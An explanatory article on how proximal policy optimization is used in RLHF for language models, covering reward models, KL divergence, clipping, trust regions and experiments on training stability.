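# Proximal Policy Optimization in RLHF: why the trained model is kept close to the original

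## What does RLHF train, and what is the model kept close to?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model then trains to write responses that this network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. For the last step, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that its researchers had published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

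Two separate mechanisms usually limit how far the model changes during this training. One keeps each update close to the recent version of the model that generated the latest batch of responses. The other keeps the model close, throughout the run, to a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning began. They are easy to confuse because both keep the model close to an earlier version and the word "proximal" seems to fit either.

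### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in some text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. To write, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

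where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A language model is already a policy, where the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set the problem up this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using GPT-2, which chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step. Their policy could write fluent English before it had received any reward, which is an unusual starting point in reinforcement learning.

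The reward typically comes at the end of a response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and the reward model scored only the finished summary. PPO turns that single score into a signal for each token by estimating an advantage, which is how much better the sampled token did than predicted at that point.

### The three stages

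*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT pipeline, which is a good worked example because the paper gives the sizes of its models and datasets.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and assembled a training set of about 13,000 prompts with answers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers in the same way it had trained the model on web text. Each step raised the probability of the tokens the human writer had used.

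The second stage produces the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the number of comparisons is far larger than the number of prompts. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and a response. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), training minimises

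$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores one response a point above another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers it and 1.31 if the person prefers the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69 either way. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for inferring scores from paired comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied it to short clips of an agent's behaviour, compares it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points likewise gives an estimate of who will win.

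The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. Because the reward has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The quality of the scores also depends on the comparisons used for training, and most of theirs were between responses from supervised models. When they trained reward models on some of the contractors' judgments and tested them on the rest, the models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the contractors agreed with each other. Still, the score is a proxy reward, a substitute for the true reward, which is the quality that people actually want, and the two can differ.

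The third stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. The policy starts as a copy of a supervised model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The cycle then repeats with new responses. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, which requires a measure of the gap between two policies.

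### KL divergence

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

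Suppose that after some prompt only two next tokens are possible, "Yes" and "Well". The original model gives "Yes" 99% and "Well" 1%. After some training, the policy gives each 50%. The divergence of the policy from the original model is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx -0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 \text{ nats}$$

The positive term comes from "Well", the token that the original model hardly ever produced; "Yes", which has become less probable, takes a little off the total. With the two models in the opposite order the sum is

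$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.676 - 0.039 = 0.637 \text{ nats}$$

The same two models thus give two quite different numbers, which is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance. People in the field often call it one anyway, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The KL penalty in RLHF takes the policy as its first argument and the original model as its second, so it averages over text that the policy writes. The penalty is large when the policy often writes something that the original model would almost never have written. It is much smaller when the policy stops writing something that the original model would have written. For example, if the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained policy drops one completely, the divergence is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. With the arguments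 reversed, it would be infinite. A policy can therefore lose much of the original model's variety and still have a small KL divergence from it.

The log probability ratios between the policy and the original model add up over a response, so small shifts per token can become a large shift overall. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats on continuations 24 tokens long, or a third of a nat per token. At that target, the policy gives each token it chooses, on a geometric average, about 1.4 times the probability the original model would, and gives the whole continuation about 3,000 times the probability.

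### Three models and two limits

At any moment in a run there are three versions of the language model to keep apart.

| Model | Usual symbol | Role | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | $\pi_\theta$ | The model in training | At every gradient step |
| Sampling policy, or old policy | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Wrote the current batch of responses | At every new batch |
| Original model, or reference policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Fixed point for the KL penalty | Normally never during the run |

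The current policy and the sampling policy start each batch as the same model. The policy generates a batch of responses, and the training program records the probability of every token in them. Gradient steps then change the current policy, but the recorded probabilities stay fixed. PPO measures this change with the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. As Lambert explains, the ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on any batch and then drifts. After a few steps, the training program discards the batch, the current policy becomes the new sampling policy, and the ratio returns to 1.

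To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 256,000 responses in 500 batches of 512, taking eight gradient steps on each batch. Over about 4,000 steps, the run therefore used 500 successive sampling policies, while the original model stayed the same throughout.

The "original" model is the one that the reinforcement learning stage starts from, and it differs from project to project. For InstructGPT, it was GPT-3 after a short round of supervised fine-tuning with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Ziegler and colleagues skipped the supervised stage in their summarisation work, so their original model was GPT-2, adjusted to sample a little more conservatively. Lambert says the original is usually the instruction-tuned model but can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

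The "proximal" in PPO means close to the sampling policy, the one that generated the current batch of data. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch without changing the policy too much. Their method stops rewarding further change in an action's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one has moved a set amount from 1. At the end of each iteration, the new policy replaces the old one. The algorithm keeps no frozen copy of the original policy, which would have been of little use because their robot controllers were small networks that started from random behaviour.

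PPO alone therefore limits how much a language model changes in each update, but not how far it can eventually move from the original. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.1%, and each batch raises that probability by 20%, the point at which InstructGPT's clipping took effect. After 30 batches, the token's probability is about 24%, even though no single update was large. In real runs, clipping is not a hard cap, and few tokens are pushed in the same direction every time. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. RLHF adds this penalty to the reward before PPO uses it, and either limit can be removed while keeping the other.

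Papers name these policies inconsistently. Schulman and colleagues measure an updated policy's divergence from the "initial policy", meaning the policy at the start of that one update, which is the sampling policy. Ziegler and colleagues use "initial policy" for the frozen original. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls the sampling policy the "current policy". The term "KL penalty" is also ambiguous. The 2017 PPO paper tried a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but that one measures divergence from the sampling policy, with the two models in the opposite order from RLHF's penalty. Both penalties have a coefficient called β, so a reader has to check which model a paper's KL penalty compares the trained policy with.

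### The reasons given for the limits

People who use these limits give three main reasons for them. Each is a claim about what happens in training that an experiment could contradict.

PPO uses clipping to keep training stable. Each batch of data comes from the sampling policy and is a reliable guide to improvement only for policies near it. Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on the same data often lead to "destructively large policy updates". If clipping also prevents this in language models, at least some runs without it should become erratic or collapse.

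The KL penalty has two justifications, both given by He and colleagues. One is that the reward model is flawed. It learned from a particular range of responses, and Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from producing outputs too different from those. (They also say it keeps the policy's output varied.) On this account, a policy that moves far enough from the original model will find responses that score well but aren't good, so the proxy reward should keep rising while the true reward falls, and the penalty should delay or prevent that.

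The other reason to keep the policy close to the original model is to preserve what the original can already do. Training on one narrow score might damage the many abilities that the reward model doesn't measure, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. A policy that stays near the original should keep more of these abilities. But this may depend on which prompts are used to measure closeness, because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts.

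## How does PPO limit each update?

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so every change to its weights makes the current batch a little more out of date. PPO limits the change because a stale batch can push the policy in a harmful direction. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it uses a fixed set of contractors' answers, which remain good examples to imitate however much the model changes.

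### Why old samples mislead

PPO belongs to a family of methods that follow the policy gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises expected reward fastest. The training program estimates it from a batch of sampled tokens:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before that token, and $\hat A_t$ is the token's estimated advantage. The gradient of the log probability points towards weights that make the token more probable, and a negative advantage reverses that direction.

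The gradient estimate gives the slope at the current weights but not how far that slope continues. A step that is too long can produce a worse policy, which then generates the next batch of training data. Because the data depends on the policy in this way, a badly chosen step size can severely degrade the policy, as Wang, He and colleagues explain in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019).

Taking one short step per batch would keep the data fresh, but generating responses is slow. Practical systems therefore use each batch for several steps, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That reuse needs a correction. Suppose the sampling policy writes a certain token 10% of the time and the current policy would write it 20% of the time. Each instance in the batch should then count double. The correct weight is the probability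 ratio, written $\rho_t$ here, and the weighted average is the surrogate objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t\,\hat A_t\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy and $p_t$ is its probability under the sampling policy. The objective is called a surrogate because it stands in for the expected reward, which the program could measure only by sampling again. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the surrogate's gradient equals $\hat g$.

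The correction is incomplete because it adjusts only for how often the current policy would choose a token at a given point, while the text before and after that token still comes from the sampling policy. Qi and colleagues work out the resulting error for language models. It is zero if the probabilities change at only one position in the response, and it grows as changes at different positions compound. If 20 tokens each become 1.1 times as probable, the whole response becomes 6.7 times as probable, but the surrogate adds the changes instead of multiplying them, which gives a factor of 3.

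### Trust region policy optimization

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), dates from 2015 and starts from a bound on this error. In the form that Wang and colleagues give,

$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; L_{\text{old}}(\pi) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)|$$

where $\eta(\pi)$ is the new policy's true expected reward and $L_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ is the reward that the surrogate predicts for it. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the two sides are equal. Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that starting point must therefore be a real improvement. The guarantee weakens as the KL divergence grows, because the bound subtracts more from the predicted reward.

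Taken literally, the bound permits hardly any movement. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600. A predicted gain of 0.1 would then be certain only if the divergence stayed below about 0.0000025 nats in every situation the policy could meet. TRPO keeps the idea and drops the constant. It maximises the surrogate subject to a hard limit on the divergence, averaged over the situations in the batch:

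$$\max_\theta\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))\big] \le \delta$$

The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the trust region. In practice, $\delta$ is set far larger than the theory allows, so TRPO as used is already a heuristic motivated by a theorem. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, searched for good values of $\delta$ on three simulated walking and hopping tasks and chose ones between 0.04 and 0.13.

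Enforcing the constraint also takes a lot of computation. To find the best step inside the region, the program needs the curvature of the KL divergence, which means computing several products with a matrix of second derivatives for every update. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO "highly inefficient" for this reason and hard to apply at large scale. Schulman and colleagues write that TRPO also doesn't work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or with a policy that shares its weights with the network that predicts rewards.

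For language models even the theorem needs repair. RLHF normally sets $\gamma$ to 1, because the reward is for the response as a whole, and $C$ is then infinite. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for responses of at most $T$ tokens and rewards no larger than $\xi$ in size. From the surrogate's predicted gain it subtracts

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any position, meaning the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Take responses of 100 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and a shift of no more than 1% at any position. The subtraction is 1.98, on a scale where the reward cannot rise by more than 2. At 200 tokens it is 7.96. Their alternative bound, which uses the shift added up over an average response, is tighter for long responses. The theory gives a good reason to stay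 near the sampling policy, but these figures are too pessimistic to say how near.

### The clipped objective

PPO seeks the same effect with ordinary gradient steps. It puts the limit inside the objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside it the two terms are equal and PPO behaves like any other policy gradient method. Outside it there are four cases:

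| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this token on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 (clipped) | None: the gradient is zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 (unclipped) | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 (unclipped) | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 (clipped) | None: the gradient is zero |

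A token's gradient becomes zero once the policy has moved its probability past the limit in the direction of its advantage. A good token that is 30% more probable than before contributes 1.2 to the objective, and would contribute the same at 50% or 100% more. A bad token that is 30% less probable contributes −0.8, even if its probability falls further.

When a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient is not cut to zero. This can happen because all the tokens share one set of weights, and a step that helps most of them can lower the probability of a good one. With the clip function alone, a good token at a ratio of 0.7 would have zero gradient, so nothing would push its probability back up. Wang and colleagues found that PPO without the minimum performed extremely badly. Schulman and colleagues describe the minimum as a pessimistic choice,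 because the clipped objective ignores gains beyond the limit but counts losses in full, and so is never higher than the surrogate.

Counting losses in full can let a single token dominate a step. A token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 contributes −10, and its effect on the weights is ten times as strong as at a ratio of 1. Some current code adds a second clip for this case, and Lambert lists 3 as the default threshold in the training library verl.

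PPO's training loop works with other objectives too, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes, and the 2017 paper tried an alternative that stays closer to TRPO. It subtracts a penalty for divergence from the sampling policy:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t\hat A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))\big]$$

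No single β suits every task, or even the whole of one run, so the program measures the divergence after each update and adjusts β for the next one. It doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01 nats, β therefore stays the same when the divergence is between about 0.007 and 0.015 nats.

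Schulman and colleagues compared these versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best target (0.01) | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best β (3) | 0.72 |

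The version without a limit has a negative score because of one task, a running robot called Half Cheetah, where training left the policy far worse than random behaviour. The differences among the limited versions are small, and the paper reports no error bars for them. The result supports having some limit much more strongly than it supports choosing clipping over a penalty.

### One batch, step by step

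*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports settings for training a model to summarise Reddit posts, closely following Stiennon and colleagues. Each batch has 512 responses, and the whole run uses a million responses in about 1,950 batches.

For each batch, the policy writes one summary for each of 512 posts, and the reward model scores the summaries. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. It is usually also a language model, but one that outputs a single number per token.

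The value function often starts as a copy of the reward model, which has already been trained to score responses. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that this raised the reward much more effectively than starting from the supervised model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable, which made it a poorer starting point for the value function.

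The program next compares the predictions with what happened. For each token it computes a surprise, $\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $V_t$ is the prediction before the token, $V_{t+1}$ the prediction after it and $R_t$ any reward that arrives at that point. The advantage adds later surprises to the token's own, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

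This is generalised advantage estimation. The summarisation settings use $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. Suppose a response has only three tokens and ends with a reward of 1.2 (leaving out the KL penalty, which RLHF subtracts from the rewards before this point):

| Token | Predicted reward before it | Reward received | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 − 1.0 = +0.6 | +0.20 |
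| 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4 | +0.40 |

The response scored slightly better than predicted overall, but its second token looks like a mistake that the third made up for. PPO will make the second token less probable and the other two more probable. These judgments depend on the value function's predictions, so a poor value function can lead PPO to make the wrong token less probable.

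The program then updates the policy by going over the 512 responses four times, taking one gradient step on the clipped objective each time. It trains the value function on the same data. Suppose the sampling policy gave a good token a probability of 10%. The token's ratio is 1 at the first step. If the first three steps raise its probability to 10.8%, 11.7% and then 12.5%, its ratio at the fourth step is 1.25, which is beyond the clipping limit, so the token contributes no gradient. The updated policy then generates the next batch, and the token's ratio is measured against 12.5% instead of 10%.

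The clip's effect depends on the number of steps per batch. AlpacaFarm also takes four steps, going over its 512 responses twice in halves of 256. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that more than one pass destabilised training and used a single pass. If the program takes one step on a whole batch, every ratio is 1 when it computes the gradient, and the clip does nothing. The clip has an effect only when the program reuses a batch or splits it into smaller ones, as Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues point out in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

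### The clip does not bound the ratio

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can still change by more than 20% per batch. The objective is flat beyond the limit, so a good token contributes as much at a probability ratio of 5 as at 1.2. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) uses this flatness to explain why the policy that maximizes PPO's objective may lie well outside the trust region.

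A ratio can leave the clipping range in a single step, because the program checks it only before the step. On the first step of each batch every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect, and the length of the step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. Once a token's ratio is outside the range, its own gradient is zero, but the gradients of other tokens still change the shared weights and may move its ratio further out. Momentum, the part of each step that an optimiser carries over from previous ones, may do the same. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples from standard control tasks and found that the conditions for a further push outward held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

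Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their simulated robot tasks, despite an upper limit of 1.2. Engstrom and colleagues tracked the largest ratio in each update of a simulated humanoid's policy, and it consistently exceeded the limit. The average KL divergence between successive policies nevertheless stayed within about the range that TRPO enforced. A single action among thousands is enough to push the maximum ratio over the limit. In well-tuned runs, then, the policy changed modestly overall, even though the probabilities of some actions changed a great deal.

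Engstrom and colleagues doubted that clipping was responsible for this. They trained PPO without clipping and tuned the remaining settings, including extras such as reward scaling that are in standard PPO code but that the PPO paper hardly covers. On two of three tasks, the unclipped version matched standard PPO within the margin of error (2,371 points against 2,513 on Hopper, and 831 against 806 on Humanoid). On the third, Walker2d, it scored 13% less. TRPO with similar extras reached 1,030 on Humanoid, well above PPO.

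The very poor score of −0.39 from 2017, which this seems to contradict, came from a comparison that gave every version the same learning rate. The best unclipped settings that Engstrom and colleagues found used learning rates about five to eight times smaller than those for standard PPO. They also capped the overall size of the gradient, which the standard settings did not. Smaller steps apparently provided much of the restraint that clipping otherwise would. Wang and colleagues, who studied similar tasks, viewed clipping more favourably. They concluded that it can't strictly confine the policy but does restrain it and help keep training stable. The findings are compatible if clipping is one of several ways to keep updates small, and a convenient one because it tolerates larger steps.

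Even a ratio that stays in range leaves much of the policy unchecked, because it concerns only the token that the policy happened to sample. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the policy sampled the first. An update that leaves the first at 50%, raises the second to 49.99% and cuts the third to 0.01% gives a ratio of exactly 1. The divergence of the old policy from the new one is about 1.37 nats, and it grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. Other samples in the batch may catch the change, but each sees only its own token. (In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, this becomes a larger problem.)

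Several methods replace the flat part of the objective with a slope back towards the range. Wang and colleagues tested a "rollback" that reverses the gradient once a ratio has gone too far, and another version that reacts to the KL divergence instead of the ratio. Both improved on standard PPO in their experiments. Simple Policy Optimization uses a smooth penalty, which Çağatan and colleagues later applied to language models:

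$$\rho_t\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

For an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this objective peaks at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.3 its slope is −0.5, so the token's gradient lowers its probability, whereas PPO's clip would make that gradient zero.

### Small updates add up

The baseline moves with every batch, so even a perfect limit on each update would let the policy change a lot over many batches. A probability that rises 1.2-fold in each of 20 batches ends up about 38 times as high as it started.

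KL divergence can grow faster than the number of updates. On a simulated hopping robot, Schulman and colleagues measured a divergence of about 0.02 nats between the sampling policy and the policy after PPO's first update. For a controller that draws a single number from a normal distribution of fixed width, 0.02 nats corresponds to moving the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation. Twenty such moves in the same direction shift the mean by four standard deviations, which raises the divergence from the starting policy to 8 nats, 400 times that of one update. Real updates partly cancel out, so this is close to a worst case. But the clipped objective has no term for accumulated distance, so RLHF uses the KL penalty to limit it.

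## Does limiting each update keep language model training stable?

The original evidence for clipping came from simulated robots that started with random behaviour. A language model is already fluent when RLHF begins, and its learning rate is usually tiny, often around one millionth. Its updates might therefore be too small to need a limit. Researchers have tested this by removing the limit.

### What an unstable run looks like

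The clearest sign of unstable training is a reward that rises for a while, then drops sharply and doesn't recover. The KL divergence from the original model may jump at about the same time. A gradual rise in divergence is normal. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert shows a healthy run of a 7-billion-parameter model in which the divergence climbed and then fluctuated while the reward kept improving. He notes that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. Another warning sign is a jump in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), which often happens because a few tokens with extreme probability ratios dominate the update.

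Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is 0.69 nats when the policy splits its probability equally between two tokens, and falls to 0.06 when the split is 99% to 1%. When entropy collapses, the policy writes almost the same response every time, so training has few differences between responses to learn from. Entropy can also climb too high, making the output increasingly random. In a badly broken run, the model repeats phrases, switches languages or stops halfway through answers.

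### Runs with and without a limit

In the most direct test with human-feedback rewards, clipping made little difference. For *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing the clip, along with a similar one on the value function, had no meaningful effect on the reward curve. The clip was rarely active anyway, taking effect less than 5% of the time on average across all their models and datasets.

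Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained model, which already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, making large, erratic updates less likely than in robot control. Consistent with this, their PPO runs achieved the highest reward with $\lambda = 1$, which gives the noisiest advantage estimates. But their comparison of clipping covers only the reward during training, and their objective still included the KL penalty.

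Clipping matters more in training with verifiable rewards, where a rule or test, such as checking the final answer, replaces the learned reward model. Most experiments with this kind of training use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that keeps the clip but has no value function. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and bases each one's advantage on how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

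Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable run should approach 100% accuracy. They took four gradient steps on each batch, which contained eight responses to each of 64 problems. When they limited how far each token's probability could move, training stayed stable and accuracy came close to 100%, but without that limit the reward eventually collapsed.

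Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the unlimited run from collapsing. Their restriction blocks an update only if the token has a negative advantage and its probability has already fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling, for example from 0.9 to 0.4. This kept training stable, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. Updates with such large falls made up at most 0.5% of the total, yet they seem to have caused the collapse. Qi and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of a token the model rates as likely may damage the model's knowledge.

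This is good evidence that some limit was necessary in that set-up, but the limit could be very loose. When a probability falls by 0.5, the ratio of new to old probability is at most 0.5, well below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8. Ordinary clipping would therefore block these updates too, along with many that did no harm.

The need for a limit also varies between set-ups. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, trained four models on maths problems in six settings that differed in model and numerical precision. With no limit, accuracy fell during training in three of the six. In the clearest case, a 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 25% to 17% on competition problems. In some of the other settings, training without a limit worked well, and clipping made results worse.

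These results don't show that the type of reward decides whether clipping is necessary, because the maths runs of Qi and colleagues also differed in allowing responses of thousands of tokens and having no KL penalty in the objective. None of these experiments removes the limit from a long human-feedback run while keeping everything else the same.

Clipping can also fail when training reuses each batch of data too many times. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems and varied the number of passes over each batch from 1 to 16. With clipping, the two smaller models collapsed at 8 passes and the largest at 16. Splitting a batch into as many as eight smaller ones, each used once, did not cause collapse by itself. But combining splitting with repeated passes could cause collapse even at four passes, when some clipped runs without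 splitting had remained stable.

### The ratio as a measure of change

PPO's clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, which can be large even when the absolute change is tiny. Suppose a good token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is 2, so PPO stops pushing it up, although it has risen by only 0.001. If a bad token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, and PPO keeps pushing it down even though the absolute change is 150 times as large.

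The difference matters for language models because their vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, most of them improbable at any given point. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 1% or less. Some of these tokens are useful. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens clipping blocked most often in a maths training run included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since", which often begin a new step of reasoning.

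In one test, removing the clip only for tokens with a probability below 10% helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn maths substantially faster. Both the upper and lower limits had to be removed. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but brought little extra speed, while removing only the lower one gave the fastest start, followed by a collapse in entropy.

Widening the clip for every token doesn't solve the problem. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 8%. An upper limit of 1.2 times the old probability lets it rise by only 1.6 percentage points. Letting it rise by 40 points would require a limit of 6 times the old probability, which would not restrict common tokens at all, since a token that starts at 80% cannot even double. The paper's method instead calculates a different range for each token from its probability.

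### Divergence PPO

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of how much the policy's whole distribution has changed. For each token in a batch, their method, Divergence PPO, works as follows:

1. The program looks up the probability $p$ that the token had when the policy sampled it, and computes its current probability $q$.
2. It treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, "this token" and "any other token". This avoids storing a full distribution for every position.
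3. It measures the divergence between the two policies on those outcomes, either as the amount of probability moved, $|p - q|$, or as a KL divergence:

$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

4. It sets the token's gradient to zero if $D$ is above a threshold and the token has already moved in the direction of its advantage. Otherwise the token keeps its full gradient, weighted by the probability ratio as before.

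The threshold in their experiments was 0.15 or 0.2 for the amount of probability moved and 0.05 nats for the KL version. With the KL version, the two tokens above change places:

| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO's clip (0.8 to 1.2) | Probability moved | KL on two outcomes | Divergence PPO (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good token, 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.00 | Blocks further increase | 0.001 | 0.0003 | Allows it |
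| Bad token, 0.90 to 0.75 | 0.83 | Allows further decrease | 0.15 | 0.072 | Blocks it |

Like clipping, the shortcut misses shifts in probability among the tokens that the policy didn't sample. A more detailed version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens and would often catch these shifts. It performed about as well as the simple version in maths training, so missing them apparently did little harm there.

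In their main tests, Qi and colleagues used verifiable rewards to train models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems, in five configurations. Divergence PPO improved faster than GRPO and reached better final results in all five, and it never collapsed. The GRPO baseline, which used a slightly raised upper limit of 1.27 (a common adjustment known as Clip-Higher), collapsed in one configuration. A version with no such limit collapsed in another.

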